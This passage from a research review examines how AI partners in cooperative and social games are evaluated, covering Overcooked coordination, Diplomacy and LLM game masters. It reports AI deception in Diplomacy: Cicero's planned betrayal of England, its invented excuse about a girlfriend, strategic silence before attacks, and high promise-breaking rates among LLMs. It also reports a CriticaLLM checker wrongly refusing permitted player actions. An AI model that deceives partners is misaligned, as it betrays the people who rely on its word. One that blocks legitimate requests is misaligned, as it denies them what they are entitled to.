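Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked players directly about an agent's contribution in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. They had developed COLE, an agent that trains mostly with the partners it cooperates with worst. 130 students played in all five kitchens with COLE and with one of four other agents. After each game, the students rated three statements from 1 to 7, including "The agent is contributing to the success of the team."

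COLE had the highest ratings and scores in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages, but in Coordination Ring people gave slightly higher ratings to MEP, an agent trained with a deliberately varied group of partners. MEP always walked counterclockwise around the ring, so people quickly learned its route and planned their own around it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which could lead to more conflicts with people.

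Li and colleagues consider the high ratings for MEP a misconception. They think people believed MEP was contributing more because its fixed strategy was easy to adapt to. This is plausible, since people credited MEP for results that depended on their own adapting. But MEP's teams also scored slightly higher than COLE's in this kitchen, so the participants may have been right. If the team would have delivered fewer soups with COLE in MEP's place, then MEP's fixed route was a real contribution, even though MEP did not adapt to help its partner.

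A fixed route helps only if the partner notices it and uses it. MEP did worse than COLE when Li and colleagues paired each agent with a program that imitates human play but is less skilled than a person.

An agent can even make a negative contribution if its partner has a different plan. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where players can serve onion or tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent has learned to make only onion soup. When its human partner starts a tomato soup, the agent adds onions to the pot, and the mixture is worth nothing. The same agent does well with a partner who wants to make onion soup.

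### Helping each other or working side by side

Even a high team score may not show whether the players helped each other. In Counter Circuit, two cooks can pass onions across the counter, or each can make soup alone. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tell these cases apart by looking for actions that depend on the other player.

They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts that it makes true. If a person puts an onion on the counter, for example, the fact "onion on counter" becomes true, and the agent can now pick the onion up. In symbols, player j's action a_j supports player i's later action a_i if

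add(a_j) ⊆ pre(a_i),

where add(a_j) is the set of facts that the first action makes true and pre(a_i) is the set that the second action needs. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions an interdependence. In the kitchen, it is a handoff.

A handoff counts as constructive if the object ends up in a soup that the team serves and is not passed in a circle. An onion fails the second test if the agent hands it straight back to the person or had already held it in the same state. Without these tests, two cooks could raise their count by passing the same onion back and forth.

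Biswas and colleagues used this measure in a study with 31 people and four agents. They chose two layouts, Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where the cooks cannot serve soup without it. The agents were COLE, MEP, a Fictitious Co-Play agent and HSP, which trains with partners that have their own preferences, such as for tomatoes. The table shows the averages with human partners. An unused offer is a handoff that the person started but the agent did not complete.

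| Kitchen and agent | Score | Constructive handoffs | Unused offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit: COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
| Counter Circuit: MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Counter Circuit: HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| Counter Circuit: Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Forced Coordination: COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| Forced Coordination: MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination: HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
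| Forced Coordination: Fictitious Co-Play | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The number of constructive handoffs rose with the score in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but hardly at all in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is largely due to the kitchen's layout, because one cook must pass the other three onions and a dish for each soup, which makes four handoffs for every 20 points. The number of handoffs should therefore be about a fifth of the score, as it is for all four agents in the table, so counting handoffs in this kitchen gives almost no information beyond the score.

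The handoff count is more informative in Counter Circuit, where two teams with equal scores worked very differently. COLE and HSP, each paired with a copy of itself, both scored 120, but COLE's team made 10.2 constructive handoffs and HSP's only 1.8.

Players can cooperate well and still have a low count, because the measure does not include dividing the kitchen sensibly or stepping aside for each other. It may also count unintended offers. A person might put an onion on the counter just to free their hands, and an agent that left it there would appear to ignore an offer. The figures of 70% to 98% therefore probably overstate how often the agents failed to accept help.

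In another test, Biswas and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by pairing the agents with a program that followed a fixed plan of supplying onions across the counter. The agents still left between 76% and 100% of its offers unused, and two of the four teams scored nothing. In a story, a clear offer could be a detail for the co-author to use, but there is no score to show whether using it was constructive.

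People rated their partners more favorably than the handoffs would suggest. In Counter Circuit, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them". Biswas and colleagues conclude that people can feel that a partner is cooperating even when the team isn't following a cooperative strategy. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The average is only slightly above the neutral answer of 3, and the statistical test assumes that 169 ratings from about 30 people are independent. People also rated their partners as more responsive in Forced Coordination, where the agents did use more of the people's offers. In Counter Circuit, people may have counted a partner stepping aside as a response.

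Biswas and colleagues also rewarded agents for constructive handoffs during training. The agents made more of them but earned about the same score as before. Developers can therefore train agents to work more closely with a partner without lowering the score much, but the extra handoffs didn't help the team serve more soup. They could still be valuable if people enjoy working this way, which this experiment couldn't test because the agents trained without people.

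### Three ways to calculate a contribution

Counting handoffs shows how much the players depended on each other, but not how many soups an agent added. To calculate an agent's contribution, an evaluator needs a value function, v, which assigns a value to every possible team's result. In Overcooked, v can be the average number of soups a team serves in a fixed time.

In an invented example, a person serves 4 soups alone, the agent serves 3 alone, and they serve 10 together. If v is the number of soups served, then v(person) = 4, v(agent) = 3, v(both) = 10 and v(nobody) = 0.

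The agent's marginal contribution is the difference between the team's result and the result without the agent:

v(team) − v(team without the agent) = 10 − 4 = 6.

This figure is the number of soups the person would lose by working alone. It is not the agent's share of the 10 soups, because the person's marginal contribution is 10 − 3 = 7, and the two figures add up to 13. The two cooks serve 3 more soups together than they would separately, and both marginal contributions include all 3.

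An evaluator can instead compare the agent with a default partner. Suppose the person serves 8 soups with an ordinary self-play agent. The contribution is then

v(team) − v(team with the default partner) = 10 − 8 = 2.

This comparison helps someone choose between agents, but the agent's measured contribution depends on the default. If the default is an idle cook who blocks a corridor, so that the person makes only 2 soups, the agent's contribution is 8 soups.

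The third method, the Shapley value, divides the whole result among the players. Imagine that the players enter the kitchen one at a time, and record how much v rises when the agent enters. The Shapley value is the average of this rise over every possible order of entry. For player i in a team of n players, the formula is

SV(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of players who entered before i. Two players can enter in two orders. If the agent enters first, v rises from 0 to 3. If it enters second, v rises from 4 to 10. The agent's Shapley value is therefore (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, and the person's is (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5. Together they make 10. Each player gets the soups they could have served alone plus half of the 3 extra soups.

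The three methods credit the agent with 6, 2 or 4.5 soups, and each figure is correct for what that method measures. But the methods are not equally useful in every kitchen. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve anything alone, so v(person) and v(agent) are both 0. If the pair serves 10 soups, each player has a marginal contribution of 10 and a Shapley value of 5. These figures would be the same whether a skilled agent made up for a clumsy person or the reverse. To find out how good the agent is in this kitchen, an evaluator has to replace it with another partner.

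The studies by Strouse and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues allow this kind of comparison because each person played with several agents. They show which agent helps people serve more soup, but not how much any agent adds beyond what a person would serve alone. To measure that, the evaluator would also have to count the soups each person serves alone.

Larger teams require many more measurements. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes human studies in kitchens for two and three cooks, with layouts in which independent solo routines don't score well. To calculate Shapley values for three cooks, an evaluator needs v for seven teams: each cook alone, each pair and all three. Li and colleagues use Shapley values with as many as 50 agents, but only in simulation and only to choose training partners. They estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which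 agents can join the team, because 50 agents have too many possible orders to check them all.

The value function also depends on who the person is. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent changed its behaviour according to its partner's skill. In one situation, with a skilled partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to help fill it. With a less skilled partner, it tended to walk to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Averaging over many people would hide this difference.

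### Why the methods don't settle the value of a story

All three methods need a value function. The rules of Overcooked provide one by awarding points for soup, although an evaluator could choose another. In the experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, being able to control a partner increased people's enjoyment of it by more than a point, even with the score held constant. Control therefore contributed nothing when measured in soups, despite its effect on enjoyment. An evaluator who uses soups can at least cite the rules, which make serving soup the aim of the game.

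A story has no such rule. Suppose a writer writes one story alone and another with an AI agent. Readers give the solo story 6 out of 10 and the joint story 7. The writer rates the experience of writing alone 5 and that of writing with the agent 9.

| Value function | Writer alone | Writer and agent | Agent's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating of the story | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Writer's enjoyment | 5 | 9 | 4 |

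The agent contributed 1 if v measures the readers' opinion and 4 if it measures the writer's enjoyment. An evaluator could average the two and get 2.5, but equal weighting is also a choice, and a publisher and a hobbyist would probably choose different weights. Whether the agent helped at all could even depend on the measure used. If readers had given the joint story a 5, the agent's contribution would have been −1 for them and still 4 for the writer.

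Using a default partner doesn't remove this problem, because the evaluator still has to decide how to value the story written with that partner. The Shapley value adds another problem because it requires a value for what the agent produces alone. Readers can rate a story the agent wrote by itself, but the writer can't rate the experience of writing a story they took no part in, so one of the values the calculation needs doesn't exist.

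The Shapley value also requires a value for the result when nobody takes part. An empty kitchen serves 0 soups, but readers cannot rate a story that nobody wrote. Suppose readers give the agent's solo story a 5, and adding the agent to its partner raises the rating by 1. If the evaluator values a missing story at 0, the agent's Shapley value is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. If the evaluator uses 1, the lowest rating on the scale, the Shapley value falls to (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so the agent's contribution depends partly on where the rating scale starts.

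Stories are also harder to repeat than games. A person can cook in the same kitchen with one partner and then another, although practice may improve the later result. A writer who has finished a story alone cannot start it afresh with the agent, because the plot and many of the sentences already exist. An evaluator can instead have each writer produce some stories alone and different ones with the agent, or randomly assign writers to work alone or with the agent. Comparing ratings across many stories can show how much the agent changes the average, but not how much it contributed to any particular story.

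## Promises, lies and persuasion in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players tell one another what moves they will make, then write down the moves they actually make. An evaluator can compare the two to measure how a player treats its partners without first scoring the result, which is the step that fails when evaluating stories.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which lets its owner keep one army or fleet. A player who holds 18 centres wins. Otherwise the survivors agree to a draw, or the game stops at a turn limit and the players score according to the centres they hold. Each turn, the players negotiate in private pairs and then all reveal their orders at once, and no rule makes them keep their agreements.

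Players still need agreements, because every power starts with only three or four supply centres and a unit cannot push another out of its province without support. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit as well as by its own side's, so two neighbours who work together can take land that neither could take alone.

### What Cicero's results leave out

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the full game with people in ordinary English. Cicero plans moves for itself and for the partner it is talking to, and a language model writes messages that fit the plan. Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

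Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split between seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues also called it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but game scores don't measure honesty or helpfulness.

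The score also doesn't show how much the talking helped. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, these copies sent full English messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, sending the parts about moves added 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games give no sign that Cicero's strength comes from its conversation, though talk might matter more with human opponents.

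### Comparing words with moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which people filled 69 of the places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The people knew they would face an AI but not which players it controlled. Before each round of negotiation, they entered the moves they planned. During the negotiation, they marked whether each message they sent was a lie and whether they thought each message they received was one. The researchers logged the plan behind Cicero's messages.

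A program called a parser then translated the messages into moves. The researchers had trained it on 8,878 hand-labelled remarks from earlier games. About half of these remarks, such as promises to think about an idea, contained no move. Finally, they compared the moves in the messages with the orders the players submitted.

In their worked example, England suggests that Germany go to Sweden and adds, "I will support you there." The message doesn't name any units, but the map shows that England means a German fleet in the Skagerrak, with support from England's own fleet in Norway. Germany agrees. Call the move to Sweden a, the set of moves Germany planned before the conversation I, and the set of orders it finally submits F. Germany has broken a commitment if

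a ∉ F,

meaning that the move it agreed to is missing from its orders. England has persuaded Germany if

a ∈ F and a ∉ I,

meaning that Germany makes the suggested move and had not planned it before. If Germany uses the fleet to attack England in Norway, it has broken its commitment. If it had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If it had planned to go to Sweden all along, England gets no credit.

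A broken commitment is not always a lie. Germany may agree in good faith and then need the fleet in Denmark to hold off France. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception anyway, because England acts on a false belief. The persuasion formula can also give England too much credit, because it counts Germany's change of mind even if Germany had its own reasons or Russia suggested the same move. To measure England's contribution, an evaluator would need to know what Germany would have done if England had said nothing.

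Neither formula depends on who wins, so both would work unchanged in Welfare Diplomacy, a variant with no single winner that *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses as a test. Its players earn points each year for centres that they do not use to maintain units. An evaluator could also adapt the formulas to role-playing by asking players before each scene what they intend to do. This would show how often the game master or another player changed someone's plans, but writing down intentions would interrupt the game, and nobody would know whether a high rate of persuasion was good.

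### Suspected lies and broken commitments

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had had the same chance. The difference is clearer between people and Cicero playing the same power. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, but as Italy they were almost level (4.1 and 3.9).

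| Sender and recipient | Messages the recipient took for lies | Messages with a detected broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 14.4% | 0.76% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% |
| People to people | 7.1% | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% |
| People to Cicero | – | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | – | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but the detector found broken commitments in Cicero's messages half as often as in human messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero.

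The evidence on deception is weaker than it appears in the table. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they found 28 broken commitments. The detector had caught 20 of them, a recall of 0.71, but had wrongly flagged 19 other messages. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.51. At that rate, about 27 of the 53 flags on Cicero's messages to people were correct, and about 18 of the 35 flags on people's messages to each other.

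The two-to-one ratio holds if the detector is equally accurate for both kinds of sender, but Wongkamjan and colleagues report a single precision figure for both combined. The parser sometimes output a made-up move when a player answered with a word or two, such as "Sure". If people wrote such answers more often than Cicero did, the detector would have wrongly flagged people more often. The difference would disappear if, for example, 70% of the flags on Cicero were correct but only 35% of the flags on people were.

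These per-message rates also depend on how much each player talks. Each Cicero player sent about 205 messages per game, while each human player sent about 107. The detector found nearly the same number of broken commitments per player per game, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. The number of promises would be a better denominator than either, since small talk contains no commitments to break. The results don't suggest that Cicero broke its word more than people did, but they also don't establish that it was twice as reliable.

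The persuasion detector was more accurate, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, so the finding that people were more persuasive than Cicero is more reliable. But Cicero's design may explain part of the difference. When Cicero decides what to propose, it considers only moves that its partner is likely to make. A partner who had already planned the move doesn't count as persuaded, so an agent that is good at guessing what others want could get a low persuasion score.

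### Why people distrusted a partner that kept its word

Players were poor judges of one another's honesty. They thought 162 messages from other people were lies, and the senders had marked 45 of their messages to people as lies, but only five messages were in both groups. Random guessing would have produced about three matches.

Human players may have distrusted Cicero because they recognised it. By the end of a game, they identified the AI players fairly reliably, with an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. They also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report lying rates of 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to other people, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives rates of about 5.3% and 2.0%.

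In 45% of the 42 survey responses, players agreed that the human players communicated transparently, compared with 17% for the AI players. In 14%, they agreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs. As in Hanabi, playing well did not necessarily make an AI a welcome partner. These results don't separate the effect of Cicero's messages from the effect of knowing who wrote them, because nobody had people rate the same messages under a human name.

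The detector checks only moves, and most lies in Diplomacy are about something else, so the players may also have noticed dishonesty that it missed. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted 842 messages that people had marked as their own lies in twelve earlier games. Only 286, about a third, were about moves. Others feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or held back information.

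It can be unclear which messages were deceptive even when players label their own lies. In a sample from the Cicero games, experts agreed with players on only three of the 75 messages that players had marked as lies, and they identified 13 lies that players had not marked. One player, as France, promised to keep out of Burgundy, marked the promise as true and then moved in, but may have meant it at the time.

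An agent can also mislead a partner by saying nothing. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes such a case in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. Cicero's messages had to match its plans, and a filter removed any that would hurt its position. When it was about to attack a partner, every honest message would give the plan away, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero went silent. In the next round it would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Partners often forgave it, at least the first time.

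The broken-commitment formula does not count Cicero's behavior here as deception, because Cicero never promised anything. Zijlstra also recalls playing against Diplodocus, another Meta agent, in a game without messages. Diplodocus entered his territory, then repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it, which he read as an offer to work together. It attacked when he lowered his guard. An evaluator would have to interpret moves as messages to code this as deception.

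### Selected cases and average rates

For *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the transcripts of Cicero's games for evidence against Meta's description of Cicero as honest. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they could attack. Cicero planned the betrayal before making the promise to England, so a later change of plan cannot explain the broken promise.

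Park and colleagues also describe Cicero attacking Russia after a non-aggression agreement, and telling a lie unrelated to moves. After a technical fault kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

These cases disprove the claim, which Park and colleagues quote from one of Cicero's developers, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". But Park and colleagues chose the cases because they were deceptive, so they can't show how often Cicero deceived people, which is what "largely honest" describes. The 53 flags on Cicero's messages to people amount to about two per game, and roughly half were false alarms. A low average rate can still include serious betrayals, because a single well-timed lie can make a player lose the game, yet it counts the same as a broken promise about a fleet that had no effect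 on the game.

### Promises by any language model

Meta trained Cicero specifically for Diplomacy, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that describes the board in text so that any language model can play. One GPT-4o judge found the promises in a model's messages and sorted them into four types, and a second checked them against the model's next orders. The betrayal rate, which is the share of promises a model broke, ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2 over eight games per model.

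| Share of promises broken | Neutrality | Defence | Support for a unit | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 65.8% | 59.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 74.4% | 62.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 71.8% | 61.6% |

These rates are shares of promises, which are a better denominator than all messages, so they aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. It also helps to separate promises by type, because an average can obscure differences between models. Kimi K2 promised joint attacks far more often than Gemini did, and models often break such promises. But with Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48% of them, mainly because it was much less reliable than Gemini about defence and neutrality.

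Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would limit them most. Incompetence could also explain part of the pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but supporting a unit requires a correctly written order, and the models often got these orders wrong. If there is no valid support order, the judge may record a betrayal even though the model tried to help. The judging was also only moderately consistent, and the standard instructions were to aim for "world domination" and "expand aggressively", so the rates describe models that were instructed to conquer.

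How often a model breaks its commitments depends on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) compared models' private plans with their public commitments in several repeated games, and found that every model ranged from almost never breaking its commitments to almost always breaking them.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models in a simpler conquest game with private, non-binding deals. People kept 65.4% of their agreements in 82 games against three AI opponents each. A mixed group of six models kept 70.2% from the same starting positions. This difference is not significant (p = 0.43), although the paper's abstract calls people significantly less reliable. People differed significantly only from the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%.

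Judging by the reasoning it wrote for itself, the same model sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group. So it kept more agreements but also deceived more often. When O'Neill and colleagues instructed agents to deceive where necessary, negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. An evaluator who checked only whether agents kept their agreements would have missed most of the change. The agents told to deceive also won 32.7% of games, compared with 22.2% without the instruction, so choosing the agent with the best results would have meant choosing the more deceptive one.

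### Tactics that count because they win

Some researchers connect the coding of conduct to the score from the start. The detector in *Should I Trust You?* combines the wording of a message with three quantities called bait, switch and edge. Suppose Austria asks Italy for help with an attack. Bait is what Italy would gain by agreeing if Austria kept its word, switch is what Italy would lose if Austria betrayed it, and edge is what Austria gains if Italy goes along. In symbols, the switch is

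u(help, promised move) − u(help, betrayal),

where u is Italy's expected future reward in the game, as Cicero's planning system estimates it. This suits a tool that warns players about offers that are too good to be true. But Cicero's story about a girlfriend proposes no move, so these three quantities cannot register it as a lie.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a model judge to label messages from about 4,000 games between people for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. None of these labels depends on who is winning, so a judge could also apply most of them to co-writers or improvisers.

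The researchers then found that all eight tactics correlated with success, measured as the number of supply centres a player gained in a year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (r = 0.24) and weakest for giving personal thoughts (r = 0.13). Even the strongest accounts for less than 6% of the variation. It is also unclear whether the tactics led to the gains or the gains led to the tactics. Players who are doing well may have more allies to talk to, and they may apologise (r = 0.18) to players they have profitably attacked.

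Li, Ng and colleagues next trained language models to negotiate more like people, using 18,420 messages from phases in which the sender's supply centres increased. They call this a corpus of "effective human negotiation tactics". The models' mix of tactics moved closer to that of people, though nobody tested whether they played better. The training data excludes messages from a player who reassured a worried ally but gained nothing that year, however good a partner that player was. Choosing examples this way brings the win condition back into the training, even though none of the eight labels refers to it. Someone training an AI co-author could use the same labels, but would have no equivalent of supply centres for deciding which compliments and apologies are worth imitating.

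## Game masters run by language models, as their players judge them

Researchers who test an AI game master usually have people play with it and then ask them what they thought, because a role-playing session has no score like Diplomacy's count of supply centres.

### One exchange at the table

A game master (GM) repeatedly describes a situation, hears what a player wants to do, rules on whether it works and updates the imagined world. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ChatRPG, a text game in which a language model is the GM for a single player. The player swings a sword at a castle guard's sword arm, hoping to disarm him. The model estimates how likely each fighter is to hit and passes the attack and these estimates to a small program. The program determines that the player's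 character deals 12 points of damage, leaving the guard with 28 of his 40 health points, and that the guard misses. The model then writes that the blow hits the guard's shoulder but that he holds on to his sword. A second model keeps a record of characters and places, so that a locked door stays locked when the player returns.

The program in this example calculated only damage, so the language model decided by itself that the guard kept his sword. An evaluator who checked the arithmetic would find no errors, but the player might feel that the game master had ignored the attempt to disarm the guard.

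A GM does more than make rulings. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (Dodd and Brown, 2026) lists a GM's roles, based on the official Dungeons and Dragons guide and earlier research. A GM writes the adventure or edits other people's ideas, decides the order of events, designs fights and magic items that suit the rules, speaks for the other characters, narrates and referees. The GM also manages the people at the table, including their quarrels and complaints about fairness. Another skill is pacing the game, for example by cutting a dull journey short or slowing down for an important choice.

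These skills can conflict. If a bad roll would kill a hero in a trivial fight, a GM who ignores it saves the story but makes every other roll less meaningful. A prepared plot can also conflict with player agency, the degree to which players' choices change what happens. A GM who accepts every idea soon has no plot left, but players have nothing to decide if the GM always protects the plot. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) requires an AI game master to be original, coherent, adaptable and faithful to the rules, and acknowledges that coherence and adaptability conflict.

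### What to ask the players

When Liapis and Denisova (2023) wrote *The Challenge of Evaluating Player Experience in Tabletop Role-Playing Games*, they knew of no validated questionnaire for such games. They propose asking about cognitive challenge, immersion, agency, attachment to the character, group dynamics and refereeing. They use immersion to mean roughly inhabiting an imagined world through a character who can act in it. Agency covers control over the character and the story, and the chance to express who the character is.

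Video game questionnaires cover some of what players judge in a game master, but some of their assumptions don't fit. One widely used immersion questionnaire assumes a screen, graphics, controls and winning. Existing questionnaires cover refereeing least, including pacing and keeping the peace among players, but evaluators of AI game masters need that part most.

A higher agency rating does not always mean a better GM. Liapis and Denisova point out that some horror games deliberately limit agency to make players feel helpless, so a GM who runs one well could get a low score. Ratings also measure the agency that players feel. If a GM offers two doors that lead to the same room, a player who never finds out may report having had a real choice. Replaying the scene with the other door would show that the choice made no difference.

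### Two versions of one game master

Jørgensen and colleagues built two versions of ChatRPG. The first sent GPT-4 the whole conversation and a set of instructions at every turn. In a pilot study, all eight players said they would play again, but they noticed that the game master lost track of items they had just picked up and changed the number of enemies. These problems grew worse as the game went on.

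The second version is "agentic", here meaning that the models reason in steps and call small programs to resolve fights, wounds and healing. It divides the work between a Narrator, which tells the story, and an Archivist, which keeps the records. Twelve people aged 21 to 30, 11 of them men, played both versions in a counterbalanced order so that practice would not favour either. They carried out six tasks, such as talking to a character and defeating an enemy, and were otherwise free to explore. After each version they answered items from the Player Experience Inventory, a video game questionnaire usually scored from −3 to 3, and some questions the researchers wrote.

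| Average rating | First version | Agentic version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 1.64 | 2.42 | 0.034 |
| Curiosity | 1.83 | 2.57 | 0.047 |
| Mastery | 0.68 | 2.33 | 0.004 |
| Autonomy | 2.17 | 2.67 | 0.194 |
| Coherent story | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.040 |
| Story adapted to the player | 1.42 | 2.27 | 0.175 |
| Likely to play again | 1.58 | 2.50 | 0.050 |

The agentic version had the higher average on all 14 measures, and Jørgensen and colleagues count nine of the differences as significant. They did not correct for running 14 tests, which raises the chance that some of the differences are luck. A strict correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0036, and the results for immersion and curiosity would miss it by a wide margin. The agreement among all 14 averages is still meaningful, but less so than agreement among 14 separate studies would be, because the same 12 people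 answered all the questions.

The two measures closest to player agency, autonomy and whether the story adapted, showed no significant difference between the versions. With only 12 players, the study could easily have missed one, but the interviews point to another possible explanation. One player felt "guard rails" in the first version and felt in control in the second. Another felt guided by the game master in the second version, whereas "in [v1] I am guiding the game master". Both described an improvement, but they might have moved the autonomy score in opposite directions. Several players found the first version too permissive. One liked that the characters in the second version had their own motives and didn't just "placate" the player.

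This complicates an earlier study's finding, reported in the survey *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (2025), that players respond better to friendly and cooperative AI game masters. Players may want a friendly tone without wanting the game master to agree to everything, so a questionnaire should ask about tone and rulings separately.

The comparison also shows that the pilot's unanimous praise meant little. All eight players said they would play the first version again, yet it did worse than the second on every measure once people could compare the two. The study cannot show which change made the difference, because the second version had new instructions, programs and division of labour all at once. The ratings also reflected more than the GM's skill, since OpenAI's content filter sometimes interrupted violent scenes, which frustrated players in a game that required combat.

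### Nine players and one reviewer

CriticaLLM runs a simplified form of Dungeons and Dragons in which a party explores three rooms and fights a final boss. One language model acts as the GM. A second checks every action that a player types and either passes it on or rejects it with a reason. Nine experienced role-players, all volunteers, tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. Berlaimont and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of players:

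| Question | No | Rather no | Rather yes | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the story coherent? | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Were the enemies' choices credible? | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Were the rejections legitimate? | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Did the checks help immersion? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Did the GM understand players' intentions? | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Did players' choices have an impact? | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Were there interesting surprises? | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

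Berlaimont and colleagues conclude that players mostly accepted the rulings but felt that their choices had only a slight impact. The first conclusion is less certain than it seems. Vanwichelen and Berlaimont report the same answers in *Large Language Models as RPG Game Masters*, the 2025 master's thesis from which the project grew, but write there that rejections often felt unwarranted because most players were playing honestly. Both readings fit the answers, since six players chose "rather yes" and nobody chose "yes".

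Some of the rejections were clearly bad. The checker blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical. It stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do the same. In a game with a Star Wars theme, the GM put a spaceship in the dungeon as an enemy, and the checker then did not allow a sword to damage it. Some players could not continue because the checker rejected everything they tried. An average rating gives little weight to such a failure, even though it ends the game for that player.

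Berlaimont and colleagues attribute the small impact of players' choices to the conflict between coherence and adaptability, and to the GM's short memory, since it was given only a plot summary and the last three turns. The rules they wrote may matter just as much. In combat, players could only attack or heal, and an attack did the damage of the hero's weapon even if the player had described a spell. A human GM following those rules might also have received low marks for impact.

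Six of the nine players said that their choices had little or no impact. If the nine were a random sample of experienced players, the true share could plausibly be between 30% and 93% (a 95% confidence interval). They were volunteers, so the real uncertainty is larger. Players could choose among four language models, and the table doesn't separate their ratings by model. All four, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small, so the ratings are weak evidence about the best current models.

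Small groups are much better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. If a fault affects a share p of players, the chance that at least one of n players meets it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A group of nine players has a 97% chance of including at least one affected by a fault that affects a third of players, and a 61% chance if the fault affects a tenth. With a single player, the chance equals the proportion of players affected.

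Matt Evans, who runs games for his friends, played one solo session each with Gemini 3.6 Flash and ChatGPT 5.5 for TechRadar's *As a human D&D Dungeon Master, AI will never replace me*. He gave both chatbots the same wizard and asked for a classic dungeon crawl with strictly random dice rolls. Gemini provided traps and fights, and its giant snake had the same health points as in the official book. ChatGPT produced a rambling mystery with little or no combat and no visible dice rolls, and he gave up after 40 minutes. He preferred Gemini "by a mile".

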